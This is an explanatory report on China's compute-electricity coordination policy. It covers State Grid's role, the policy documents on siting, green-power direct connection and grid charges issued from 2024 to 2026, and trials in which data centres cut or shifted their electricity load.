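# State Grid Corporation of China and the compute-electricity coordination policy (算电协同)

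## Why China began to coordinate data centres with the grid

Compute-electricity coordination (算电协同) is the Chinese policy of planning, operating and trading computing capacity and electricity together. It involves building data centres where power is available, adjusting their consumption when electricity is short, and selling them wind and solar power on terms that suit both sides. Officials adopted it because artificial intelligence was rapidly increasing electricity demand in a few places while wind and solar were approaching half of the country's generating capacity. The grid companies, above all State Grid Corporation of China (State Grid), do much of the practical work.

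### State Grid and its neighbours

State Grid builds and runs transmission and distribution lines. SASAC, the commission that supervises companies owned by the central government, grades its performance every year. SASAC's *State Grid Corporation of China* (2016) says the company was founded on 29 December 2002 with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. According to doc.surf's *State Grid Corporation of China*, the 2002 reform broke up the former State Electric Power Corporation and left the power stations with separate generating groups. State Grid therefore mostly carries electricity that other companies produce. Government agencies, rather than State Grid, write energy policy: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is the economic planning agency, and the National Energy Administration (NEA), the regulator and planner under it.

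Fortune's *State Grid* (2026) lists revenue of $555 billion, about 1.35 million employees and a service area covering about 88% of China's land, with Zhang Zhigang as chief executive. State Grid's social responsibility report, *社会责任报告* (2026), reports that the company serves more than 1.1 billion people in 26 provincial-level regions. It also reports sales of 6.54 trillion kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 2025 and a peak load of 1,235 gigawatts (GW) that summer.

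Other companies run the grid in the rest of the mainland. China Southern Power Grid, also state-owned, covers Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan. *算力用电创新高 多地加码新能源,绿电直连新政开启消纳新模式* (Chen, 2026) puts the highest load there at 275 GW in late May 2026. State Grid covers only the east of Inner Mongolia, through a subsidiary, and a separate company runs the western grid, known as Mengxi. Which company deserves credit for a project depends on where it is. Ulanqab, one of the best-known computing centres in the country, is on the Mengxi grid, and the large Gui'an cluster in Guizhou is on China Southern's.

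### East Data, West Compute

Most of the demand for computing comes from the crowded eastern provinces, while the best land for wind and solar power lies in the north and west. In 2022 the government responded with "East Data, West Compute" (东数西算), a programme that steers data centres towards the electricity. It designated eight regions, called hub nodes, for national data-centre clusters. New data centres there must now take more than 80% of their power from green sources. Yuan (2025) explains in *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* that central and western sites take more of the work that can wait, such as offline analysis and backup storage, while eastern sites keep the services that need a quick reply.

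Jia (2026), in *算力用电年均新增一千亿度以上，怎么接住？*, reports from an NEA briefing of 30 October 2026 that the hubs' computing load has driven the national increase, with electricity use rising by an average of about 39.5% a year over three years. But distance still limits what can move. *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, a Caixin Global cover story by Zhao, Fan and Han, quotes a computing executive who says that sending training data from east to west over the network might take months, so companies sometimes ship hard drives instead.

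Moving data centres west does not ensure that electricity is available when they need it. Tong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *电力-算力协同*, distinguish this mismatch in time between green power and computing from the mismatch in place. A data centre in the Ningxia desert may be next to a solar farm, but it also runs at night, when the farm produces no power. China was also wasting more of its available wind and solar power. According to the rating agency Dagong Credit, the share used fell between 2024 and 2025 from 95.9% to 94.3% for wind and from 96.8% to 94.8% for solar. Computing that could be shifted to windy and sunny hours would use some of that surplus.

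### Energy and power

Energy is the amount of electricity used over a period, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and power is the rate of use at a given moment, measured in kilowatts or megawatts (MW). A site that runs steadily at 100 MW uses 876 million kWh a year. A site that runs at 200 MW for half the hours of the year uses the same energy but needs lines and transformers with twice the capacity. Generation also has to match consumption from second to second, or the grid's frequency drifts from its set value, which is 50 hertz in China.

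Wang Zesen works at the research institute of State Grid Jibei, the State Grid subsidiary for northern Hebei, next to Beijing. Wang told Zhao and colleagues that people discussing computing tend to focus on the amount of energy, whereas in grid operation "the core issue is instantaneous power".

Data centres' electricity use looks manageable at the national level. According to Jia, the NEA puts it at 170 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kWh) in 2025, or 1.6% of national consumption, and expects 800 TWh in 2030, about 6%. That is an average load of roughly 19 GW in 2025 and 91 GW in 2030, while China has 4,130 GW of generating capacity. But if the NEA's percentages hold, data centres will account for about a fifth of the growth in Chinese electricity use up to 2030.

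The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, gives a different figure of 196 TWh in 2025, or 1.9%. Zhao and colleagues, who report the academy's figure, do not explain the difference, and neither does Jia. Both percentages fit the same national total of 10,368 TWh (S&P Global, *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time*, 2026), so the two bodies must differ in what they count as computing or in how they measure it.

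| Estimate | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEA, 2026 | 170 | 800 | Jia |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | 196 | 500, or 700 if AI growth is explosive | Zhao and colleagues |
| Earlier government figures | 150–200 | 400 | Yuan |
| Goldman Sachs, early 2025 | about 200 | almost 600 | Yuan |

The forecasts are less reliable than the counts. The academy starts from a higher base than the NEA but forecasts a lower final figure, and the NEA's forecast for 2030 is double the government figure that Yuan cited in April 2025.

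The strain appears in local figures. Zhao and colleagues report that computing in Datong, an old coal city in Shanxi, used more than 6 TWh in 2025, about 40% more than the year before and more than the city's coal industry used. That averages nearly 700 MW, and computing now makes up 26.2% of the load on the local grid. In Zhangjiakou, in State Grid Jibei's territory, data centres use close to 30% of the city's electricity. A national surplus of generating capacity does not help either city if the lines and substations around it are fully loaded.

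Planners cannot easily build ahead of such demand, partly because a substation takes years longer to build than a data centre and partly because they do not know how much power a new site will use. Some centres reach 80% utilisation at once, while others stay at 10% to 20% for years.

### How AI loads behave

The two main kinds of AI computing are training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. Training keeps thousands of specialised chips at or near full power for days or months, so its hourly power demand resembles that of a large, steady factory, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Power demand from inference varies with use over the day and week and can surge suddenly, and operators can hardly postpone the work while users wait for replies. It also peaks in the daytime, adding to ordinary commercial demand.

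Over milliseconds, the power draw of training is unsteady. The chips compute in near lockstep, pause together to exchange results, and start again. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an Nvidia H100 chip's power draw falls by 80% almost instantly during a pause, so a load of 35 MW might drop to 7 MW. Zhao and colleagues report much smaller swings of 10 MW at a gigawatt-scale site, or 1% of its load. Both figures could be right, since the pauses would average out at a site running many unrelated jobs but not at a site with one giant training run.

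Regular swings in power demand can do more damage than their size suggests, because power systems have natural frequencies at which distant generators oscillate against each other. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) analyses how slow, repeated changes in training load could excite these oscillations. The paper models the risk using representative load profiles because it lacked field data. The *EasyRider* design reduces such swings inside the data centre, using capacitors and batteries in the server rack to stretch a sudden drop in demand into a gradual change over tens of seconds. A grid company could require such equipment as a condition of connection, without having any say in when the computing runs.

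These swings are hard to absorb in northern Hebei, where renewables make up more than 81% of generating capacity. Renewables connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that do not by default steady it the way the momentum of a heavy spinning turbine does. The data centres are electronic loads too, so supply and demand can both change very quickly.

Another failure, the sudden disconnection of many data centres at once, has actually happened. The standard example comes from northern Virginia, the largest data-centre cluster in the United States. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, reconstructed the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment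 switched the line back on several times, as designed, in case the fault had cleared. The fault remained, and the area went through six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

About 1,500 MW of load disconnected from the grid, all of it data centres. Their own protection systems, not utility equipment, had switched them to batteries and generators. Many of these systems count disturbances, and after three dips within a minute they typically keep the site on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. Generation now exceeded the remaining load, so frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Zhao and colleagues describe the rise as dangerous, but NERC found that it was not high enough to cause concern. NERC was worried instead because operators had planned for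 the sudden loss of a power station but not of so many customers, and because the next event could be bigger.

On 22 July 2026, a fault on another Virginia line sent about 3,800 MW of load to backup power, the largest such event yet for PJM, the regional grid operator. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports a frequency peak of 60.092 hertz and a recovery within nine minutes. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, explains that so many sites act together because companies copied the same reference designs from campus to campus, and identical settings trip at the same moment.

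Zhao and colleagues present the Virginia incidents as a warning to Chinese regulators, though they report no Chinese equivalent. Data centres in China are also sensitive to power disturbances. Wang Hongzhi, the head of the NEA, said in May 2026 that even slight deviations in power quality could cause data errors or equipment faults (Liao, 2026, *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*).

### Planning, operation and trading

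The meaning of "compute-electricity coordination" is not yet settled. *算电协同标准体系规划研究* (He, Chen et al., 2026), from State Grid's information centre, divides it into space and time, technology, and markets, and was still proposing a framework of standards for it in July 2026. The most practical division, into planning, operation and trading, comes from Economic Daily's *算电协同助力算力网建设* (2026).

Planning means deciding together where to build data centres and power infrastructure. Planners place data-centre clusters near the big desert wind and solar bases in the west, and near coastal nuclear plants and offshore wind farms in the east. Substations and lines are built somewhat ahead of demand, because a badly placed data centre is hard to correct later and dispatching cannot add capacity to a full line.

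Once a data centre is running, coordination takes place over hours and minutes. Some of the site's demand may be flexible load, which can be reduced, delayed or moved elsewhere in response to grid conditions or prices. Economic Daily lists computing tasks that can wait, cooling equipment during summer peaks, and backup power supplies. It also calls for research on how sudden rises and drops in data-centre load affect grid stability. This is the Virginia problem, and solving it depends more on better protection settings than on flexible schedules.

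Electricity trading gives data centres a reason to take part. They can buy green power under contract, and time-of-day prices can make it cheaper for them to run when electricity is plentiful. This works only if whoever decides when a job runs faces those prices. Often that is the company renting the computing rather than the building's owner, so Economic Daily recommends passing time-of-day prices on to computing customers as well.

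The government's stated aim for 2027 is an energy supply for AI that is secure, green and economical, but these goals conflict. Solar power from a neighbouring plant is green and can be cheap. In Zhongwei, in Ningxia, a combined solar and wind project by the generating company Datang should cut the price to 0.36 yuan per kWh, about 20% below the local average, according to Zhao and colleagues. But solar and wind output varies, and Dagong Credit warns that a supply fluctuation during training can waste large amounts of computing and data. Batteries or a standby connection to the public grid keep the supply steady but add to the cost. Ordinary grid power in the east avoids that expense, but about 70% of it comes from coal, according to International Energy Agency figures that Yuan cites.

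Operators cannot ignore the difference in cost, because electricity makes up 60% to 70% of a data centre's running costs, according to Dagong Credit. Flexible load can partly help, since a site that can cut its demand on a windless evening needs less backup. This only works for computing that can wait, and in June 2026 Economic Daily still listed the feasibility of shifting such work as something to explore.

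## The policy documents, 2024 to 2026

Chinese national agencies issued about a dozen documents on computing and electricity between December 2023 and the autumn of 2026. The binding rules cover where companies build data centres, how much green power those sites use and what they pay for the grid. The agencies have so far only encouraged flexible computing.

### Siting and green power come first

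The policy's precursor is a set of opinions on East Data, West Compute and a national computing network, issued in December 2023 by five authorities, including the NDRC and the National Data Administration, which oversees data and computing policy. Its main goal was a preliminary national system of computing infrastructure by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). The agencies also had to ensure that at least 80% of computing centres' power was green, according to the South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year*. Electricity otherwise had a small part in the opinions. *算电协同* (2026), by Zha, Liu and colleagues, analysts at the broker Huayuan Securities, quotes a passage that includes "compute-electricity integration" in a list of mechanisms to explore, between network transmission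 and revenue sharing.

The July 2024 plan for green data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), is stricter. It divides the work among the NDRC, the NEA, the National Data Administration and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). New large data centres should go first to the hub clusters. A city whose data centres are still less than half full after a year should not, in principle, plan another large one. Projects at hub nodes may use at most 1.2 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computing equipment. New data centres there had to get more than 80% of their power from green sources by the end of 2025. Officials examine each project's plan for renewable power during its energy-conservation review.

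The same plan is much less strict about how data centres operate. It encourages sites "with the right conditions" to join demand-side management, and encourages regions to explore direct supply of green power.

The 80% requirement is also weaker than it looks. NDRC and NEA's *关于2025年可再生能源电力消纳责任权重及有关事项的通知* (2025), known as Document 669, required provinces to assess aluminium smelters against their green-power quotas for 2025, but only to monitor new data centres at hub nodes. Compliance depends mainly on green certificates, each of which represents 1,000 kWh of renewable generation. A data centre can therefore run on coal power at night and buy certificates for solar power that someone else used at noon.

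Certificates cost about 5 yuan each, according to Zha and colleagues. A site that runs steadily at 100 MW could cover 80% of its consumption for about 3.5 million yuan a year, roughly 1% of its electricity bill even at a low price of 0.36 yuan per kWh. Wei and Jin (2026), in *绿色算力赋能 Token 出海的挑战与路径*, write that most new AI computing centres at hub nodes had passed 80% by early 2026. Because certificates count towards that figure, it does not measure how much of the centres' demand coincided with wind and solar generation.

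### Item 14 of the August 2024 plan

In August 2024, the NDRC, the NEA and the National Data Administration made compute-electricity coordination a type of energy project in their plan for the power system up to 2027, *加快构建新型电力系统行动方案（2024—2027年）* (No. 1128). The plan has nine programmes, on subjects from long-distance transmission to electric-car charging. Item 14, in a programme on making renewables easier for the grid to handle, calls for "a batch" of coordination projects.

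Planners are to choose sites for data centres and power infrastructure together, weighing computing demand against local wind and solar resources. Projects should try pooled green supply (绿电聚合供应), in which renewable plants supply nearby data centres through joint trading. Projects should also combine batteries and other adjustable resources, so that data centres use a higher share of green power and need less guaranteed capacity from the grid.

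That last aim matters most to a grid company. A data centre that might draw 100 MW needs 100 MW of lines, transformers and generation available, even if a neighbouring wind farm supplies it most of the time. If batteries or postponed computing can reliably keep its draw from the grid to 70 MW or less, the grid company can plan for 70 MW instead of 100.

Item 14 contains no target, penalty or budget, so it is encouragement rather than a binding requirement. The plan covers flexible demand separately, in Items 23 and 24, which call for demand response equal to at least 5% of peak load in selected regions, and about 10% where conditions allow, along with a batch of virtual power plants. Neither item mentions data centres. Item 2 calls for better tolerance of voltage and frequency disturbances and gives renewables, car chargers and batteries as examples. It does not mention data centres either,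 although data centres drawing 1,500 MW had disconnected at once in Virginia weeks earlier.

### Document 650: who may connect directly

Green-power direct connection (绿电直连) is a dedicated line from a wind, solar or biomass plant to a particular user. The NDRC and NEA set national rules for it in *关于有序推动绿电直连发展有关事项的通知* (Document 650) of 21 May 2025. The plant is on the user's side of the boundary with the public grid, so the grid company treats the plant, line and user as a single customer. A project may also operate without a connection to the public grid.

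Four groups qualify:

- new electricity demand of any kind;
- existing users with their own coal or gas plant, if they have paid their renewable-energy levies in full and cut that plant's output;
- existing exporters that have to lower their emissions;
- renewable plants that have not started building their grid connection, or cannot connect because the grid has no room for their output.

Document 650 does not mention data centres. A new data centre qualifies as new demand, but an existing one with no power plant and no export business generally does not. Inner Mongolia's trial rules for single-user projects (2026) loosen this slightly by counting an extension to an existing site as new demand if the owner has not yet applied to the grid company for supply.

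Any kind of company except a grid company may invest in a project, so State Grid cannot own these plants and lines as an investor. It must connect eligible projects without discrimination, meter them and supply the backup they contract for.

Developers must size the plant to the load. Each year, the user must consume at least 60% of what the plant could generate, and that power must cover at least 30% of the user's consumption, rising to 35% by 2030. The plant may normally export no more than 20% of its potential output. It may export only where a spot market runs continuously, and not when the region already has more renewable power than it can use.

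Suppose a data centre uses 1,000 GWh a year and its plant could generate 500 GWh. The data centre must use at least 300 GWh of the plant's power, which just meets both minimums. The plant may sell up to 100 GWh to the grid. The remaining 100 GWh will be wasted unless the data centre uses it too. Official figures for unused wind and solar power will not include any of this waste, because the government's 2026–2030 power-system plan, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, excludes these projects.

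Because the thresholds are annual, a project can meet them and still depend on the public grid every night. A hub-node data centre at the 30% minimum needs another 50 percentage points of green power from trading or certificates.

Each project declares how much capacity it wants from the public grid and must keep its exchange with the grid within that limit. A project that causes its own power cut is responsible for it. Except in emergencies, grid dispatchers follow the project's submitted schedule. The declared limit caps a data centre's draw, but the grid company has no say over when the computing runs.

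### Document 1192: which grid charges remain

Document 650 requires projects to pay the usual charges for transmission, system operation, cross-subsidies and government funds, and forbids provinces from waiving them, but does not explain how to calculate them. In September 2025 the NDRC and NEA said that local-use projects had been slow to develop, mainly because project boundaries, responsibility for supply and the cost of backup were unclear. Their pricing notice, *关于完善价格机制促进新能源发电就近消纳的通知* (2025), or Document 1192, took effect on 1 October 2025.

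The difficulty is that a site with its own plant takes little electricity from the grid on a windy day but may need its whole connection on a still one. If it paid for transmission by the kilowatt-hour, it would contribute little to a line that the grid company must keep ready. Document 1192 therefore moves the transmission charge from energy to capacity:

monthly charge = existing capacity charge + (energy tariff × average load factor × 730 hours × connection capacity)

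The load factor is the average for large industrial users in the province, and 730 is the number of hours in a month. The part in brackets is what an average user with the same connection would pay in transmission charges per kilowatt-hour.

Zha and colleagues list the 110-kilovolt tariffs in State Grid Jibei's territory as 21.6 yuan per kilowatt a month for capacity and 0.0972 yuan per kWh for energy. They assume an average load factor of 50%, at which a directly connected data centre would pay about 5.7 million yuan a month for a 100 MW connection, however much electricity passes through it. If it could manage with 70 MW, it would pay 4.0 million. An ordinary customer using a 100 MW connection at an 80% load factor would pay about 7.8 million.

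The last aim of item 14 now has a financial incentive behind it. A data centre saves money by needing less grid capacity, whether through batteries or flexible computing. But once it is below its limit, the transmission charge gives it no incentive to move work from one hour to another. That incentive has to come from the price of electricity itself.

The project also pays the system operation fee, which covers balancing and reserve plants, and a charge for line losses. Both currently apply only to electricity it takes from the public grid, though the agencies intend to move the system operation fee towards capacity-based charging too. The project is temporarily exempt from new cross-subsidy costs on the power it generates and uses itself. A project with no grid connection pays none of the charges for backup supply.

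Projects that need full backup for reliability may stay on the ordinary tariff, which could appeal to a cautious data-centre operator. However, these projects then pay the transmission tariff on all the power they use, including power from their own plant.

### Data centres become adjustable load

NDRC and NEA's *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), also from September, mainly concern what AI can do for energy companies, such as forecasting output and inspecting equipment. The numerical targets, including five specialised AI models and ten demonstration projects by 2027, apply to those uses. The opinions set only general goals for computing's own electricity, which are a firmer foundation for coordination by 2027 and a clean, economical and safe way of powering computing by 2030. They list virtual power plants, batteries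 and electric cars as flexible resources, but not data centres.

In March 2026 the policy entered the central government's main annual and five-year documents. The Government Work Report, which the premier delivers to the legislature, mentioned compute-electricity coordination for the first time, listing it with very large AI computing clusters as new infrastructure. According to chinapolicy's *the AI+ energy action plan*, the 15th five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, called for laying out green power and computing together. Both documents make coordination a priority but leave the ministries to decide how to carry it out.

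The NDRC, NEA, MIIT and National Data Bureau then issued the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026), dated 8 April and published on 8 May. Wang Lin (2026) reports in China Energy News that it has 29 tasks in ten areas. The plan sets the 2027 aims of a secure, green and economical energy supply and much better interaction between clean energy and computing. By 2030, it aims for the supply of clean energy to AI computing to be among the best in the world.

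Under this plan, Jia reports, electricity prices are to guide how data centres manage their energy and where operators send computing jobs, including to sites on other grids. The plan encourages data centres to act as flexible load and supports their entry into the markets for energy, demand response and ancillary services, which keep the grid stable. It also encourages new sites to sign multi-year contracts with renewable generators. Wang adds that the agencies want to explore direct supply from nuclear power and hydrogen, and encourage data centres to install batteries that can help keep the grid's voltage and frequency steady.

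The July 2024 plan had already encouraged some data centres to manage their demand. The 2026 plan adds a market role and a way to pay for it. However, it still uses the verbs "encourage" and "support", and chinapolicy judges that sophisticated pricing is still an aspiration.

Not every document reflects the change. Item 37 of the 2026–2030 power-system plan, which covers computing, mostly repeats item 14: joint planning, pooled green supply, a higher green share and reuse of waste heat. Flexible computing is absent, even though the plan aims for more than 50 GW of virtual power plants by 2030. Item 37 also drops the aim of reducing the grid capacity that supplies data centres and includes a commitment to meet their need for highly reliable power. Grid planners who follow it have little reason to assume that data centres will cut their load.

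### Shared connections and the first count

Document 650 allowed one user per project, which is awkward for a data-centre park with several companies. Document 688, issued by the NDRC and NEA in May 2026, extended direct connection to groups of users. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026), several users, generally excluding homes and farms, can share green power through a single line. A translated extract at gmt8press shows the same 60%, 30% and 35% thresholds as before, and chinapolicy notes that computing facilities have priority. Shanghai's implementation plan (2026) sets a target of 500 MW of generation in such projects by 2030.

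According to Jia, the NEA reported on 30 October 2026 that 24 provinces had issued supporting rules by the end of September, and that local authorities had approved 12 direct-connection projects for computing. These made up just over 10% of all approvals, so the national total was below 120. Ulanqab has approved 14 direct connections for users of all kinds but has signed agreements for 109 computing centres, so direct connection is still an exception among data centres, even where officials favour it.

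### Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhongwei

Developers started work on the three best-known projects before the rules were complete. Two are in western Inner Mongolia, where Inner Mongolia Power runs the grid. Only the third, in Zhongwei, is in State Grid's territory.

| Project | Grid operator | Dedicated wind and solar | Expected supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Inner Mongolia Power | 360 MW in the first phase | 43% of the data centre's power, later more than 86% |
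| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Inner Mongolia Power | 300 MW, with 45 MW of storage | More than 800 GWh a year, or about 40% |
| Zhongwei, Ningxia | State Grid | 500 MW of solar, with 1,500 MW of wind planned | 4,300 GWh a year when complete |

The generating company China Huadian began the Horinger project in 2024. Li Chao, who manages Huadian's local subsidiary, told Yang and Zhang (2026), in Xinhuanet's *算电协同（上）*, that the company had used the phrase 算电协同 when it named the project. The National Data Administration later recognised the project as a demonstration. The project's software compares the weather forecast with the computing load. It charges the batteries and runs more computing when wind and sun are strong, and discharges them when wind and sun are weak.

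The software also stops power from flowing back into the public grid. Document 650's spot-market condition alone would not require this, because western Inner Mongolia's spot market had already entered formal operation, the fifth in China to do so, according to the region's 2025 plan for electricity-market reform. Huadian expected to finish the second and third phases in 2026, raising direct supply from 43% to more than 86%.

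The Ulanqab plant has supplied a data-centre base run by Zhongjin Data since July 2025. Jia puts the power it generates for the site's own use at more than 800 GWh a year, which is at least 38% of the 2,100 GWh the base is designed to use. Chinapolicy puts the share at around 40%, or about 840 GWh. The remaining 1,260 GWh or so has to come from green power that the operator buys in the market and, as a last resort, from the public grid.

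The shortfall is larger at some hours than the annual figure suggests. At full design use, the base would draw 240 MW on average. With no wind or sun, the 45 MW of storage could meet less than a fifth of that, and only until it ran down. The public grid would have to supply at least 195 MW, so the project still needs a large connection.

An underused data centre would have the opposite problem. According to chinapolicy's summary of his views, Yue Hao, an engineer at State Grid Jibei, reports that data centres in the north-west reach only 30% of their planned load by their fifth year. At that level the Ulanqab base would use 630 GWh a year. Even if its demand perfectly followed the plant's generation, it could use only about 75% of the output, and with ordinary weather it might well miss the 60% minimum in Document 650.

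The Zhongwei project is much bigger. Ma's *China powers up first green energy project with direct link* describes 500 MW of solar panels already supplying the city's cloud-computing base, with wind farms to follow. If Document 650's minimum applies to the finished project, the data centres will have to use nearly 2,600 GWh of its output a year. That is more than the total designed demand of the Ulanqab base, and the wind farms will be hard to justify under the rules unless Zhongwei's computing grows enough to use that much electricity.

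## State Grid's trials of flexible data-centre load

A data centre can help the grid by using less electricity during peak demand, or by moving work to hours when wind and solar power are plentiful. State Grid's subsidiaries have tried both since December 2025, with reductions ranging from 50 kW to just over 100 MW. The smallest reduction clearly came from computing tasks, but the source of the largest is much less clear.

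### How one event works

On a hot evening, air conditioning keeps demand high while solar output falls. Grid dispatchers forecast the peak and choose a signal. State Grid's Shanghai subsidiary uses different signals for ordinary economic conditions, tight supply and emergencies, according to *上海，算力追风* (Tang and Yang, 2026). Orders that protect the grid's security override everything else. A virtual power plant then sends the data centres on its platform a price or a request to reduce their load.

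Each operator sorts its tasks by how long they can wait. In Nantong, Jiangsu, State Grid's local company separates real-time computing from adjustable work such as data backup and model training, Huanqiu (环球网) reports. The company encourages operators to run the adjustable work at night or when wind and solar output is high. A training run can pause and later resume if the software has saved a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and its progress.

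If a task cannot be delayed, the operator may still be able to move it by running the same model in another province, redirecting users' requests there and letting the local processors go idle. China Telecom's Lingang computing centre in Shanghai requires the first piece of an answer to reach the user within three seconds, even during a move. It also keeps spare processors so that it can take the work back if the new site fails. The two sites may use different chips, so Lingang adapted its platform to four Chinese brands of chip as well as Nvidia's.

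The operator can also cut the site's demand on the grid without changing the computing, by temporarily turning down the cooling or switching to batteries or diesel generators. This gives the grid the same relief but does not make the computing more flexible.

Finally, the grid company reads the site's meter and compares the reading with a baseline, an estimate of what the site would have drawn without the request. AI training makes baselines unreliable. Zhu Chengshi of Siemens said in *智算中心上演交付竞赛，算电协同迎来双向基建大考* (Guo, 2026) that a training site's power use can fall to 25% of its usual level while it prepares data, then jump back to full load. If a 20 MW job reached that stage during an event, the meter would show a 15 MW reduction even if the operator had done nothing in response to the request.

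### When moving a task pays

An operator gains from moving a task to a cheaper place or hour if:

energy used × price gap + any payment from the grid > cost of data transfer + cost of delay + expected cost of failure

A low estimate of the price gap is 0.09 yuan per kWh, based on two sites in the north. *赤城县打造环京算力产业发展新高地* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that Chicheng, a county in Zhangjiakou, plans to supply its new computing park at 0.45 yuan per kWh. The expected price in Zhongwei is 0.36 yuan. For a high estimate, chinapolicy cites Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud, who says a 1 GW data centre saves about 5 billion yuan a year by being in a cheap region instead of on the developed coast. That is 0.57 yuan per kWh if the data centre runs at full load all year.

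State Grid's trial between Wuxi and Qinghai in July 2026 increased the use of green power by about 984 kWh. If all of that power ran work moved from Wuxi, the move saved an estimated 89 to 561 yuan on electricity. It would have saved money overall only if data transfer, delay and risk together cost less than that. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a company that saves one dollar on western electricity but spends two on bandwidth.

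The amount of data to transfer depends on the kind of work. Moving a training job requires sending its dataset, which can be enormous. If the destination already has a copy of the model, an inference service needs to send only requests and answers. Inference can therefore be easier to move than training, as long as users can tolerate slightly slower replies.

Delay is costly because an AI chip's hourly rental price is far higher than the cost of the electricity it uses. Tang and Yang cite a rental price of $2.35 an hour, or about 16 yuan, for an Nvidia H100 in March 2026. The chip draws up to 700 watts, so moving an hour of its work saves about 0.40 yuan even at the high price gap. Including the rest of the server and the cooling might double the saving. Pausing a chip that would otherwise be busy therefore loses 20 to 40 times as much as it saves.

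Pausing computing work costs the operator very little if it has idle chips that can do the work later or elsewhere. Flexible computing should therefore be cheapest at underused data centres, although these also have less load to cut.

*Optimal Operation Method for Computing Power-Electric Power Coordination Considering End-to-End Completion Latency* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds part of this trade-off into a scheduling model. The model chooses when to send each task, by which route and to which data centre. It counts the time the task spends waiting to be sent, crossing the network, waiting for the next scheduling period, queueing and running. It minimises the cost of supplying power plus the total delay multiplied by a weight that in effect sets a price on each hour of delay.

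In one test, five tasks each carried 20 to 35 gigabytes of data and had 4 to 16 hours to finish. Power costs fell in the simulations, and the tasks met their deadlines. However, the costs that the model minimises exclude bandwidth fees and the cost of a failed transfer, both of which would concern an operator.

### From 50 kilowatts to 100 megawatts

| Date | Trial | Size | Speed or duration | Source of the reduction |
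|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Shanghai to Fujian | 50 kW | Moved within 3 minutes | Inference tasks |
| 25 May 2026 | Zhejiang to Qinghai | No power figure | Not given | Training tasks |
| July 2026 | Shanghai, city-wide | 97.8 MW | Two-hour window | Power adjustments, diesel generators and moved tasks |
| 14 July 2026 | Wuxi to Qinghai | 984 kWh more green power used | Not given | Moved and rescheduled tasks |
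| August 2026 | State Grid Jibei | 100.64 MW | About 10 minutes to respond | Not disclosed |
| September 2026 | Wuhan | 15 MW connected | Not given | Not given |
| 28 October 2026 | Yangzhou platform | No power figure | Continuing service | Deferrable and movable tasks |

In the first trial, State Grid's Shanghai branch and China Telecom simulated a local peak in electricity demand. A virtual power plant platform selected language models and video-recognition software running on 104 AI processors, and the work moved to Fujian without interruption. This cut local demand by about 480 watts per processor, which is plausible for AI chips under load. The trial is good evidence that inference can move between provinces, but it was very small.

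State Grid Zhejiang moved large AI training jobs from a data centre in Jiashan to one in Qinghai during peak hours. A press release carried by Barchart reports that this reduced carbon emissions per token, the unit of text that a model processes, by 62%. Shifting work to midday, when solar output peaks, reduced emissions by about 36%. These figures reflect how clean the electricity was at each place and time, but do not measure how much load left the Zhejiang grid at the peak.

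Shanghai then tried citywide coordination. *Shanghai's computing-grid coordination marks a national first* (Li, 2026) reports that sixteen operators took part, including Alibaba, China Telecom's Shanghai branch and the data-centre company GDS. They adjusted their sites' power use, switched to backup diesel generators where necessary and moved tasks to other regions. The reduction was 97.8 MW, which Li compares to shutting down almost 140,000 H100 chips. Li does not break this figure down by method, so the share that came from burning diesel is unknown.

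A test on 10 July was probably part of the same exercise, since Tang and Yang also describe it as the largest adjustment of computing load by a Chinese city. State Grid Shanghai and China Telecom's Lingang company moved inference work to Karamay, in Xinjiang, in four minutes without interrupting the service. Tang and Yang give no power figure for the transfer itself.

Data centres are still a minor source of flexible load, even in Shanghai, the city that has tested them most. The total reduction was about 0.2% of the city's record load of 42.2 GW that month, and about 6% of the 1.65 GW peak response that China Daily's *Shanghai spearheads advanced digital electricity management ecosystem* (2026) reports for all the city's virtual power plants.

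The Wuxi trial used electricity prices instead of a request to cut load. On 14 July, prices rose in Wuxi during peak hours while Qinghai had cheap surplus solar power. State Grid Qinghai moved non-urgent work from Wuxi to Qinghai University's supercomputing centre and rescheduled some of Qinghai's tasks to midday, according to Sxcoal's *Qinghai power grid completes cross-province computing dispatch test*. The extra green power was only as much as four standard server cabinets use in a day.

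The Jibei event in August was a response to a real shortage. Load on the northern Hebei grid had set several records that month. During an evening peak, State Grid told data centres in the area that supply was tight and invited them to help, Jia reports. Eleven volunteered and freed more than 100 MW of supply capacity in less than 10 minutes. Daily News' *China's Computing Power Electricity Consumption Surges, Driving Computing-Grid Coordination* puts the figure at 100.64 MW, about 2,000 times the first Shanghai reduction.

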